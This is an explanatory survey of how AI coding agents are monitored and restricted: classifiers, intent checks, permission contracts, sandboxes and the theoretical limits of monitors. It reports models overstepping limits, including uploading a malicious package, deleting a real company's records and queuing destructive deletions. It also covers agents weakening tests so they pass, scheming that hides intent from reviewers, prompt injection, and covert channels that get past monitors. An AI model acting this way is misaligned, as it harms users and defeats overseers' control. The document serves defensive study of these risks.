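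In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project). Claude listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. Auto mode would block this because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

To save time, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and reasons through the case only if the quick answer was to block. OpenAI's reviewer considers the user's intent together with the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough.

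If the checker approves, the harness runs the action. If it refuses, the harness returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer route and not work around the block. A mistaken refusal then does less harm, because the agent can often finish the job another way. But continuing after a refusal also gives an agent that keeps trying to get past the checker more attempts, so both products limit refusals. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

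A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the retry and can refuse again. Auto mode goes beyond checking that an action fits the user's task. It has a category of "hard denies", including sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve even when the user asks. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

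When one agent delegates work to another, its instructions take the place of the user's message, so the second agent's actions would all appear authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts. It also reviews the second agent's actions at the end, in case something that agent read hijacked it, and attaches a warning to the results if the review finds a problem.

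### Checking the user against the organization

Auto mode and auto-review mostly treat the user as the source of authority, whereas *Intent-Aware Protection* also tests the user's request. It combines its three trusted sources, the organization, the agent's role and the developer, into an "Intent Profile" for each agent. The organization's policies take precedence, followed by the role and then the developer's configuration. A lower source can only fill in details that higher ones leave open.

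A language model extracts the profile once, and again only when the policies or configuration change. The profile covers the agent's purpose, the kinds of work it may do, the tools and data it may use and under what conditions, and what it must refuse or refer to someone else.

Let C(a, h, P) equal 1 if action a, in context h, is consistent with profile P, and 0 if it is not. An agent preserves intent over a task if C equals 1 for every action it takes. A single 0 counts as "intent drift". A malicious request is not drift in itself, because an agent that refuses it stays within its profile. The Microsoft team's detectors are language models that approximate C, and the team does not assume that any program can compute it perfectly.

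The pre-execution detector receives the profile, the user's request, the earlier conversation and any tool outputs. It works down the following list and assigns the first label that applies.

| Label | Condition | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The request has an explicit aim of attacking or compromising security | Copy the cloud credentials to an outside address |
| Abusive | The user is deliberately repurposing the agent, without attacking anything | Do private freelance work disguised as a company bug |
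| Out of scope | The request is innocent but outside the agent's job | Plan a holiday |
| Benign | The request fits the profile | Repair the failing test |

The difference between "abusive" and "out of scope" depends on whether the user is acting deliberately, so the detector has to infer the user's intent as well as read the request. In the team's tests of protections, the correct response to both was a full refusal, so confusing them would not matter much, but it could matter to a company that wants to redirect confused employees and report dishonest ones.

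A second detector runs after the agent has acted and also receives the tool calls in order, the resulting changes and the final answer. The team also uses the profile to rewrite or block incoming text and to strengthen the agent's standing instructions.

To test the first detector, the team had a language model write conversations for 35 invented agents, with the correct labels fixed in advance, and kept 887 of the conversations. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a detector's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, averaged over the four labels. A model with no information about the agent scored 43%. The same model scored 45% with the full policies and configuration, and 79% with the extracted profile. Most of the gain came from requests that were innocent but out of scope, where the score rose from 8% to 76%.

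The small gap between 43% and 45% is surprising, since the full documents contained the information in the profile. The result suggests that a checker needs the agent's limits stated explicitly and does not reliably infer them. But the test somewhat favours the profile, because another model wrote the policies as short, tidy summaries, and the model that extracted the profiles had also helped vet the test conversations.

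The detector that runs after execution had a more independent test. It scored more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle office work, travel, banking and workplace chat while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. When a successful attack was compared with another run, both picked at random, the detector scored the attack higher about 95% of the time. The figure was 91% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares actions with the user's request alone. At a fixed cut-off, however, AlignmentCheck raised fewer false alarms, and 96% of its flags were correct, compared with 76% of the detector's. Only 97 runs contained no attack, so the test shows little about ordinary work. None of the four agents was a coding agent.

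When the incoming text was rewritten, the agent handled 85% of cases correctly, compared with 78% with an existing filter. Rewriting also lowered its success on legitimate requests to 91%, from 97% with no protection. All of these methods depend on what the organization has written down. If no policy mentions weakening tests, the profile will probably not mention it either.

### Looking for the model's own purpose

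Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could submit a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

Anthropic applied several methods to this problem when it investigated its own incidents. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while writing that its surroundings were a simulation. Investigators wanted to know whether the model acted on that belief or only used it as an excuse.

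Their main method was to read the chain of thought, the text the model writes between actions. It gives a reason for each step in order, and a monitor can read it while the agent works. The method works only if the model honestly writes down the considerations that affect its choice. Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always write down everything they think, and it regrets having relied on Claude's stated beliefs in its first account of the incidents. A model may also learn to hide its real reasons if training rewards or penalises the reasoning text. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but by April 2026 it had found that some training runs had used the reasoning text by accident.

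Investigators can also question the model in the middle of a task. They cut a copy of the transcript at a chosen point, insert a message from a person, such as "Are you connected to the real internet?", and record the reply. The reply may contain things the model had not volunteered. This method relies on the model knowing its own reasons and reporting them honestly. The phrasing of the question can also change the reply. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different answer than a pointed one did.

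Investigators can test a model's intent without relying on its self-reports by rerunning it on edited transcripts. They change a piece of evidence, let the model continue from there, and have another model judge whether it still takes the harmful action. In the Mythos 5 case, they edited a tool's output to make the environment look more clearly real or more clearly simulated. If the model uploaded the package because it believed the systems were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. The procedure fits Ward and colleagues' definition of intent because it tests a proposed reason by removing it.

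However, the model may behave differently if the edited transcript is not believable. The earlier harmful steps also stay in the transcript, so the model may continue simply because it has already started. Anthropic found signs of this in all three incidents it studied in depth.

Other methods examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language and another that scores how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word. These tools might reveal a concern that never appears in the text. But the first tool's translations can include made-up content, and the second tool can only score single words, so Anthropic gives more weight to a finding when both point to the same idea. Both tools also require access to the model's internals, which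 a company that rents a model over the internet does not have.

In an audit before release, testers instead build situations that might tempt a model to misbehave and measure how often it does. The developer can then retrain or withhold the model before it causes harm. This method assumes that the tests cover the situations that will matter and that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of behaviour as serious as that in the incidents. Its testers had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved without going beyond the permitted targets.

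They have now added one, but it has a limitation that is hard to avoid. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both methods depend on the model's honesty. Reruns and activations avoid this dependence, but their results are more open to interpretation. The investigators also used language models to classify much of the evidence and could not check every judgment by hand.

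Most of these methods are better suited to investigating what an agent did than to deciding whether to allow its next command. For live use, Anthropic now asks outside testers to run a monitor over the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to tell the monitor what the exercise permits. If the model goes outside those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Intent also has to be reassessed during a run. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, criticized OpenAI for relying on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. Alabi would reassess whenever a long-running agent gains a new tool or capability.

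### Judging the agent that fixes the test

If the agent runs a shell command to search the laptop for another credential, auto mode should block the search, because the developer never offered one. But if the agent opens the credential file with its file-reading tool, the original design allows this without a check. The classifier can intervene when the agent tries to use the credential. In Codex, the agent would have to request network access to use the credential, and the reviewer would examine that request.

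When the malicious employee asks the agent to send the credentials to an outside address, the action no longer passes just because it matches the request. Auto mode's hard deny covers this case, and a Microsoft detector should label the request malicious. The employee can still send the credentials without the agent's help.

Weakening the test is harder to catch. The edit stays inside the project folder, so neither product's checker would normally examine it. Even if one did, changing the test arguably counts as fixing it. Editing test cases until they pass was typical of the cheating that researchers knew about in early 2026, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). A reviewer of the finished code might notice the weakened test. OpenAI has a separate model review every code change proposed inside the company, and such a reviewer can assess whether the program now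 works without knowing what the agent intended.

To find out what the agent intended, an investigator could start with its chain of thought, where the agent might have written that it could not find the bug and decided to loosen the test. If the text is ambiguous, the investigator could stop a copy of the run after the edit and ask the agent whether the original fault is still there. Or the investigator could add a specification that confirms the test was right and rerun the agent. An agent that really believed the test was outdated should now leave it alone, while one that was only trying to get a pass might loosen it anyway. Before release, the company that trains the model could give it a test that no honest change can pass and count how often it cheats. All this is a lot of work for one failing test, so it makes more sense for that company than for the developer using the model.

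The agent replaces the signing key because it believes the planted notice, and its reasoning might consist entirely of a sincere plan to keep the software working. An investigator looking for a bad motive would then find none. Microsoft's detector for completed runs has a better chance of catching the change because it receives both the notice and the edit that followed. If the profile states that text in a tool's output carries no authority, the detector could flag the change before the developer publishes it.

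### Why good intent is not enough

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for agents that are trying to do what the user asked. Some overeager agents understand the goal but take steps the user would not approve. Others misjudge what an action will affect. In one case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. In another, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training in progress on hundreds of processors. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran.

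In Anthropic's security exercises, a model also caused harm through an apparently sincere mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. The mistake seems to have been genuine, because the model attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic still calls the behaviour reckless because the model almost never questioned its assumption.

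The developer's agent could make a smaller version of this mistake. Suppose the failing test uses a live database, and the agent mistakes it for a disposable copy and decides to reset the data. Its reasoning would be honest, and resetting a test database is a normal part of fixing a test, so a task-consistency check might approve the command for the same reason the agent proposed it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when Claude doesn't know enough about the user's environment. The check would help here only if someone had recorded that the database is live, whereas a read-only account would protect the data either way.

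## The case for turning the task into enforceable permissions

A read-only database account protects the data only if someone created it before the agent started. Supporters of a third view want to derive such limits from the task itself. A person or a model reads the user's request once and writes the permissions the job needs, and ordinary code then enforces them on every action. In a task-consistency check, by contrast, a model makes a new judgment about each action. Writing the right permissions is the hard part of the third approach, but nobody has to judge the agent's motives, because the code treats the same call the same way whether the agent is hijacked or merely confused.

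### From a request to a permission

Designers first have to decide which text counts as the request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes IGAC, a system that derives permissions only from the authenticated user's message. Attachments, web pages and tool outputs may inform the agent's plans but cannot add permissions. If a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export every record, IGAC should refuse the export because the user didn't ask for it.

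Next, the request has to become rules that a program can apply. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write these rules from the user's request and the list of available tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example "allow a Slack message only if the recipient is alice". The permissions are typed, meaning that the arguments are numbers, strings or lists, so code can test a call without interpreting prose. Before each call, Progent applies the rules that forbid, then the rules that allow, and blocks any call that matches neither, all without using a model. After a refusal, the agent normally gets an error message and can try another route.

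Some tasks need permissions that nobody could list from the user's request alone. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do items in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the user to summarize their recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, so the attack reaches the agent as text in an email, just as the legitimate request did.

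Progent lets a model propose a new policy as information arrives, then compares it with the old one. The new policy is a narrowing if the old one already allowed every tool call it allows, and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, decides which it is. Narrowings, such as limiting Slack messages to alice after the agent has looked up the user's name there, take effect immediately, while expansions wait for approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the updates.

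*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may cause Progent's update step to relax the policy. The solver detects any such relaxation, but someone still has to reject it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, which the Microsoft team also used, and on a second benchmark, ASB. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it.

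Those runs approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The distinction between narrowing and expansion therefore blocked nothing, and the reduction in attacks came from the policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone, with no updates, cut successful attacks to 2.5%. Refusing all expansions worked better than approving them all, and having a person review every policy cut successful attacks to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few of them to check.

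### Checking where a value came from

A rule about the recipient works when the policy writer knows who the recipient should be. But if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number comes from a document, and permission to pay allows payment to an attacker's account as well as the supplier's. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) tested this with five current models, and a realistic injection fooled all but one. In every simulated setting, some attack also defeated the comparison defences, which either restricted actions or tracked where values came from. The paper proposes accepting a value only if a trusted source supplies it or enough independent sources support it, with copies of one source counted once.

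CaMeL, a 2025 design, tracks data through the whole task. As Shi and colleagues describe it, it works out from the trusted request which steps to run and how data should pass between them, so untrusted data cannot change the steps. They object that CaMeL requires developers to alter the agent's internal architecture and affects how well the agent does its job. Progent needs only a checking module between the agent and its tools.

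Other designers attach the tracking to individual permissions. *AGENTCAP* (2026) issues a token for one approved action on one resource, with a time limit and a maximum number of calls. It also checks the origin of sensitive arguments, so it can permit a payment the user requested but reject a payee that came from a document. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) labels the data as well. When a user asks for an expense summary to send to their manager, Alice, the summary carries a label derived from the receipts. The mail system will then send it to Alice but not to Bob.

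A rule of this kind could stop the coding agent from copying the attacker's signing key out of the test output, but coding agents routinely copy from test output, usually for good reasons.

### Making the check and the effect one step

Suppose a developer approves a script, and the agent edits it before the harness runs it. The approval was genuine, but it didn't cover the edited version. The developer may also withdraw the approval, or the company may replace its policy, before the script runs.

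*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with a specification called EBL-Core. It builds on earlier rule systems such as AgentSpec, which pairs a triggering event with conditions to test and a way to enforce the result. AgentSpec's designers applied it to code execution, robots and self-driving cars. EBL-Core adds a common procedure for the step just before an action takes effect.

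The agent must first specify every detail of the action that matters, including the exact target and contents. The system computes a digital fingerprint of the fully specified action and checks the action against the user's structured intent, two layers of policy and any required evidence, such as a current approval. The lower policy layer can add restrictions but cannot weaken the upper one. If every check passes, the system records the decision and can issue a grant, which permits that one action once. Changing the recipient of a transfer changes the fingerprint, so the grant no longer applies.

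When the agent uses the grant, the system checks the conditions again. Let s be the state of the protected system and Δ(s, x) its state after action x. A successful use moves the pair (grant unused, s) to (grant used, Δ(s, x)) in a single step. Wu and colleagues don't allow the second check and the action to be separate steps, because something could change between them. If a user revokes the grant while the agent is trying to use it, the action goes through only if the use happens before the revocation.

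Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, built a small version for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one transfer. Another 100 trials, which tried to use and revoke a grant at the same time, all ended in a valid state. These tests show that the procedure can work as specified in one program's memory. They don't show that a company could block every other route to the money. Wu and colleagues don't claim this, or that the structured intent matches what the user meant.

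For a coding agent, the approved action would have to include the script's contents as well as its name. Test runs are harder to cover because pytest imports many other files, and approving only the command would let the agent change any of them before running it.

### A policy for the failing test

The closest fit to the running example is PORTICO, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, designed for coding agents. It starts from a written task contract, which lists what the agent may use at once, what it may request later, when each temporary permission ends, and what it may never do. A contract for the developer's request might look like this, in simplified form:

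```
request:        "Fix the failing login test."

allow:          read   src/ and tests/
                write  src/login.py
                run    pytest tests/test_login.py

on request:     write  src/session.py, until the login test passes

ask developer:  write  tests/test_login.py

never:          read   the cloud credential file
                use    any network host
                run    git push

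otherwise:      refuse
```

Suppose the agent finds a bug in `src/login.py` and proposes an edit. The harness translates the call into an operation and a resource, finds a matching line in the task's permissions, and makes the edit. If the bug continues into `src/session.py`, the agent can request access to that file. PORTICO would then issue a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and the kind of access requested. The handle stops working after the test passes in a run that the monitor itself started. The agent cannot extend it by writing that it needs more time.

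Now suppose the agent tries to open the cloud credential file to investigate a possible login problem. The harness blocks the attempt whether the agent is trying to help, has read a planted instruction, or has found a persuasive argument for an exception.

An edit to `tests/test_login.py` is the ambiguous case. The test may expect an error message that the team changed last month, or the agent may be loosening the test because it couldn't find the bug. "Fix the failing login test" could cover either edit. This contract sends the proposed change to the developer. If the policy writer had read "fix" more broadly and put the test file under "allow", the agent could have weakened the test without breaking a rule.

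Another gap is that the contract may not stop the agent from replacing the signing key with the attacker's. It blocks the replacement if the key is in a file outside the writable list, but permits it if the key is in `src/login.py`, because the rule restricts which files the agent can change and not what it writes in them.

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, the agent broke the contract in every run with full access and in 86% of runs with a coarse sandbox, but never under PORTICO. The same contracts set the limits and defined what counted as a violation, so the lack of violations under PORTICO is evidence that the code enforced the contracts, but not that the contracts were good.

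A more informative test isolated the effect of expiring permissions by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse an old permission, the version without expiry allowed it all ten times, while PORTICO always refused. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, however, the agent stayed within the contract even with full access, so those runs showed that PORTICO works on real code but not that it improved safety.

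### When the policy writer misreads the request

IGAC offers the best evidence on misread requests, because its designers measured the interpretation of requests separately. IGAC turns each request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may touch, limits on their effects, and an expiry time. However badly a model writes the certificate, it can only reduce the permissions that the agent's account already has. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because the certificate must be accurate and the system must not underestimate what a tool will do.

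Three open-weight models wrote certificates for 55 requests each. They correctly identified the kind of action, such as an update, in 73 to 85% of cases, but the exact resources to act on in only 18 to 58%.

The designers then ran the complete system on invented office tasks. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action took effect, but the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. In 24 of these, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate lacked a tight enough limit. None of the 108 harmless trials finished without review. Thirty-six produced a draft, and most of the others failed because the agent sent a malformed call.

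The absence of unsafe actions is weaker evidence that certificates work than it seems. IGAC runs on top of a gateway that already turns risky changes into drafts, and the designers never ran the models with that gateway alone. In simpler tests with scripted agents, the gateway alone also let no unsafe action take effect.

In response to the misreadings, the designers propose relying less on the model. Ordinary code would convert amounts and record names into a standard form and reject certificates that omit them. When applied to the recorded trials, the strictest version of these rules eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. The designers wrote the rules after studying the failures, so the rules may do worse on new ones.

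A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't need. Telling a model to be more cautious would not fix both errors, and might make it leave out more of the permissions a task needs.

Santos-Grueiro proposes taking contracts from existing project rules, such as lists of protected files and test targets, with templates for common jobs. Eight templates recovered 35 of 36 contract structures in a test on new cases. That is encouraging for routine work, although Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

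A policy can accurately reflect a user's request and still be harmful if the request itself is harmful. Shi and colleagues assume that Progent's users mean well, so a developer who pastes in an attacker's prompt would get a policy that serves the attacker. As a remedy, they propose a fixed policy, set by the organization, that takes precedence over any policy derived from the task. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of agent permission systems, found that only one of the systems it covered takes malicious users into account.

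### When the work outgrows the policy

Developers often can't say in advance which files debugging will involve. On 37 coding tasks that mostly required extra files or tools, agents limited to PORTICO's initial permissions succeeded 21% of the time. When they could request the additions listed in the contract, they succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 97% under a fixed list of allowed tools. In a separate set of 42 runs, PORTICO completed 31, while a version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask again.

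Santos-Grueiro accepts this drawback because a leftover permission, unlike an unfinished task, is not visible. But the contract's author has to foresee every addition the agent might need. In the example, the agent can request `src/session.py`, but if the bug is in `src/clock.py`, someone has to change the contract.

Other systems let the user grant permissions during the task. *AC4A* (2026) blocks a call until the user adds the missing permission on a dashboard, and the agent then retries the call. *Access Control for Agentic AI* tries to make the choice clearer. If one plan fits the existing permissions and another would send the user's receipts to an outside service, the system offers the first plan and describes the second as an expansion of permissions that would share the receipts with that service.

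Asking a person to widen a policy gives them back some of the work, and people tire of such requests. Claude Code's users, for example, began approving prompts without much attention. Requests to widen a policy at least come up less often than requests to approve a command, and they can show what will change. Users also need to be able to correct a bad decision, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* found only six systems that clearly let users change or revoke permissions they had already set.

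### When the permission is for a shell

Typed permissions suit tools whose names and arguments show what they do, but a shell command often shows very little. PORTICO extracts the files, network addresses and type of operation from a command when it can, and otherwise refuses the command or asks for explicit approval. Santos-Grueiro limits the guarantee to actions that pass through the monitor and that its tool catalogue describes correctly, and does not claim to cover arbitrary shell syntax. IGAC similarly denies a call or asks for clarification when it can't bound the call's effect. These rules could interrupt a coding agent with a question before a large share of its useful commands.

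The main tests of Progent and IGAC don't cover this problem. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but gave the agent AgentDojo's office and banking tasks. The version of Progent that needs no change to the agent also misses built-in tools that bypass Progent.

The designers respond by putting a sandbox beneath the permission checks. Santos-Grueiro assumes a sandbox throughout and uses PORTICO to decide which of the reachable resources the agent may use at each stage. In the example, the harness can refuse a direct request for the credential file, but the contract also allows pytest, and a test can open any file that its process can read. The developer therefore has to repeat the "never" lines in the sandbox settings. The sandbox can also keep the test run from writing to `src/session.py` before the agent has permission to change it.

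## What monitoring and proof can establish in principle

PORTICO's contracts and the sandbox beneath them depend on software that can determine whether the agent's code obeys a rule. Elia Zaitsev's claim that observing actions is a solvable problem and judging intent is not also depends on such software. Computer scientists have studied the limits of this software since the 1950s, and their results support only part of the claim. A monitor can stop some actions with certainty, whatever the agent's reasons, but many of the rules operators want take a form that a monitor cannot enforce.

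### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch one run of a program and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls, operating-system kernels, and harnesses that refuse tool calls work this way. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or would have done with different data.

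Let σ stand for a run, finite or infinite, and let ok(σ) mean that the monitor's criterion accepts it. In slightly simplified notation, Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule P only if the rule meets three conditions:

```
(1)  P(Π)    means  ok(σ) for every run σ in Π
(2)  ¬ok(τ)  ⇒      ¬ok(τσ) for every continuation σ
(3)  ¬ok(σ)  ⇒      ¬ok(σ[..i]) for some finite i
```

Here Π is the set of all runs the program could produce, τ is a finite run, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Condition 1 means that each run passes or fails without comparison to other runs. Condition 2 means that nothing a program does later can undo a violation. Condition 3 means that every violation shows after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, regardless of how much harm a violation would cause.

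Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it allows every step except a send. The developer with the failing test could apply this rule to the cloud credential file. If the agent reads the file and then tries to use the network, the violation happens at a definite step, and the monitor can stop it there.

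Suppose a rule requires the agent to eventually restore any test it disables. No finite record can show a violation, because the agent could still restore the test at its next step. A deadline of ten more tool calls would make the rule enforceable, since the monitor can stop the agent before the eleventh, although the test would then stay disabled. A deadline of ten minutes would not, because the time would still run out after the monitor stopped the agent.

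Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this result to agents whose actions are irreversible. For example, a monitor could enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment if it could hold each payment back until the confirmation arrived. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce that rule. Ray also shows that a gate's guarantee depends on which conditions it can check reliably. Ordinary code can add up transfers and enforce a daily limit. A ban on emailing personal information to strangers, however, relies in practice on a fallible judge to recognise personal information, so the gate can apply the judge's decision correctly and still let a prohibited email through.

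Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. The first assumption is hard to meet even for the simple rule about sending, because a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and an agent with a shell can use any of them.

### Rules about where information goes

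A developer might prefer a more precise rule that lets the agent use the network but forbids anything it sends from depending on the credential. Schneider points out that rules about information flow fail condition 1. Whether a secret influenced a message depends on what the message would have been with a different secret, and a single run does not show this.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a scheduling assistant. The user lets it share when they are free, but not why they are busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free slots are the same but the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Either offer is fine by itself, but together they show a violation because the offer changed with the hidden reason.

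Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that watches single runs and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of this kind. The rule requires any two runs with the same authorized information to produce the same disclosure. A single run always satisfies this because it matches itself, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

They then tested nine language models as judges. When the models reviewed the assistant's actions one at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked a step in three trials, close to its rate on a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17. Most of the judges could recognize the violation but needed the second run to do so. These results don't mean that agents often leak in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did in 80 trials designed to tempt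 it.

An operator can compare runs, as Pandey and colleagues recommend, or generate the disclosure from authorized information alone. Most systems instead enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system of this kind for agents that use a shell. Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

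Tether labels files by sensitivity and carries the labels along when data moves. In Sistla and colleagues' running example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. On two coding benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope and stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through programs Tether cannot trace, such as databases, though a policy can block all contact with these programs.

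Even a strict rule covers only the channels its designers thought of. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives confidential data to an untrusted program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass it to its owner. The program might store the data where the owner can read it later. It might encode the data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as its bill. Or it might use what Lampson called a covert channel, something never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is. (Security engineers now use "covert channel" for hidden uses of storage as well.)

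Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent these leaks, but Lampson considered that "quite impractical". A trusted operating system could instead block the known channels, or accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

The code a coding agent returns is a possible channel for leaks, like the bill in Lampson's example, and the developer can't close it without giving up the work. Network rules can therefore make leaks slower and harder, but they don't prove that nothing gets out. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them even from channels that nobody has identified. Lampson also noted that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its output, whereas a leak usually leaves none.

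### Reading the code before it runs

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, limits how well an operator can avoid these problems by inspecting each program before it runs. Under the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a given program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. For example, a checker can always determine whether a script contains the word "delete", but not always whether the script will delete anything.

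*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it "opens the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which the paper lists as an open problem. The same construction works for any unsolved computation. A checker that judged all such programs correctly could determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

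A checker that runs the program in isolation can confirm a violation if the program opens the safe, but it can't confirm compliance this way, because the program could still open the safe after a million uneventful steps. The table combines Schneider's results with Pérez-Acle's for programs with no time limit.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it during one run? | Can a checker eventually confirm every violation? | Can a checker eventually confirm every compliant program? |
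|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes, if it can detect and block the operation | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | Only by blocking some harmless runs too | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No | No |

With a time limit, the checker can answer all of these questions by running the program for the full time. But Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers before time runs out, it is wrong. A checker that is always right therefore takes about as long on some programs as running them in a sandbox.

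These results allow useful checkers that sometimes give no answer. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones. A programmer can also supply the code with a proof, and a simple program can then check that proof.

Hard cases may also be rare unless someone builds them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for only eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. These results show that a checker can have a very low error rate on ordinary cases even though the general problem is undecidable. They do not predict how well a checker would do on agents' code, because random instructions are a poor model of what agents write.

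Rice's theorem also gives Zaitsev less support than it might seem to. It limits what can be predicted about a program's actions from its code, so it counts against one way of checking actions and gives no reason to think intentions are harder to check. *The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* applies the theorem to alignment and concludes that no procedure can decide any non-trivial alignment property of a sufficiently general AI. This rules out a perfect check for every possible system and input, but it still allows a task-consistency check, which only aims to usually detect when an agent has departed from its task, for example by looking for someone else's password when asked to repair a test.

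A sandbox does not need to predict what code will do, because the kernel can refuse a forbidden operation when the code attempts it. The sandbox can still fail if the kernel has a bug or the developer left the wrong folder open, and Rice's theorem does not help to determine whether either has happened.

### Why actions do not settle purpose

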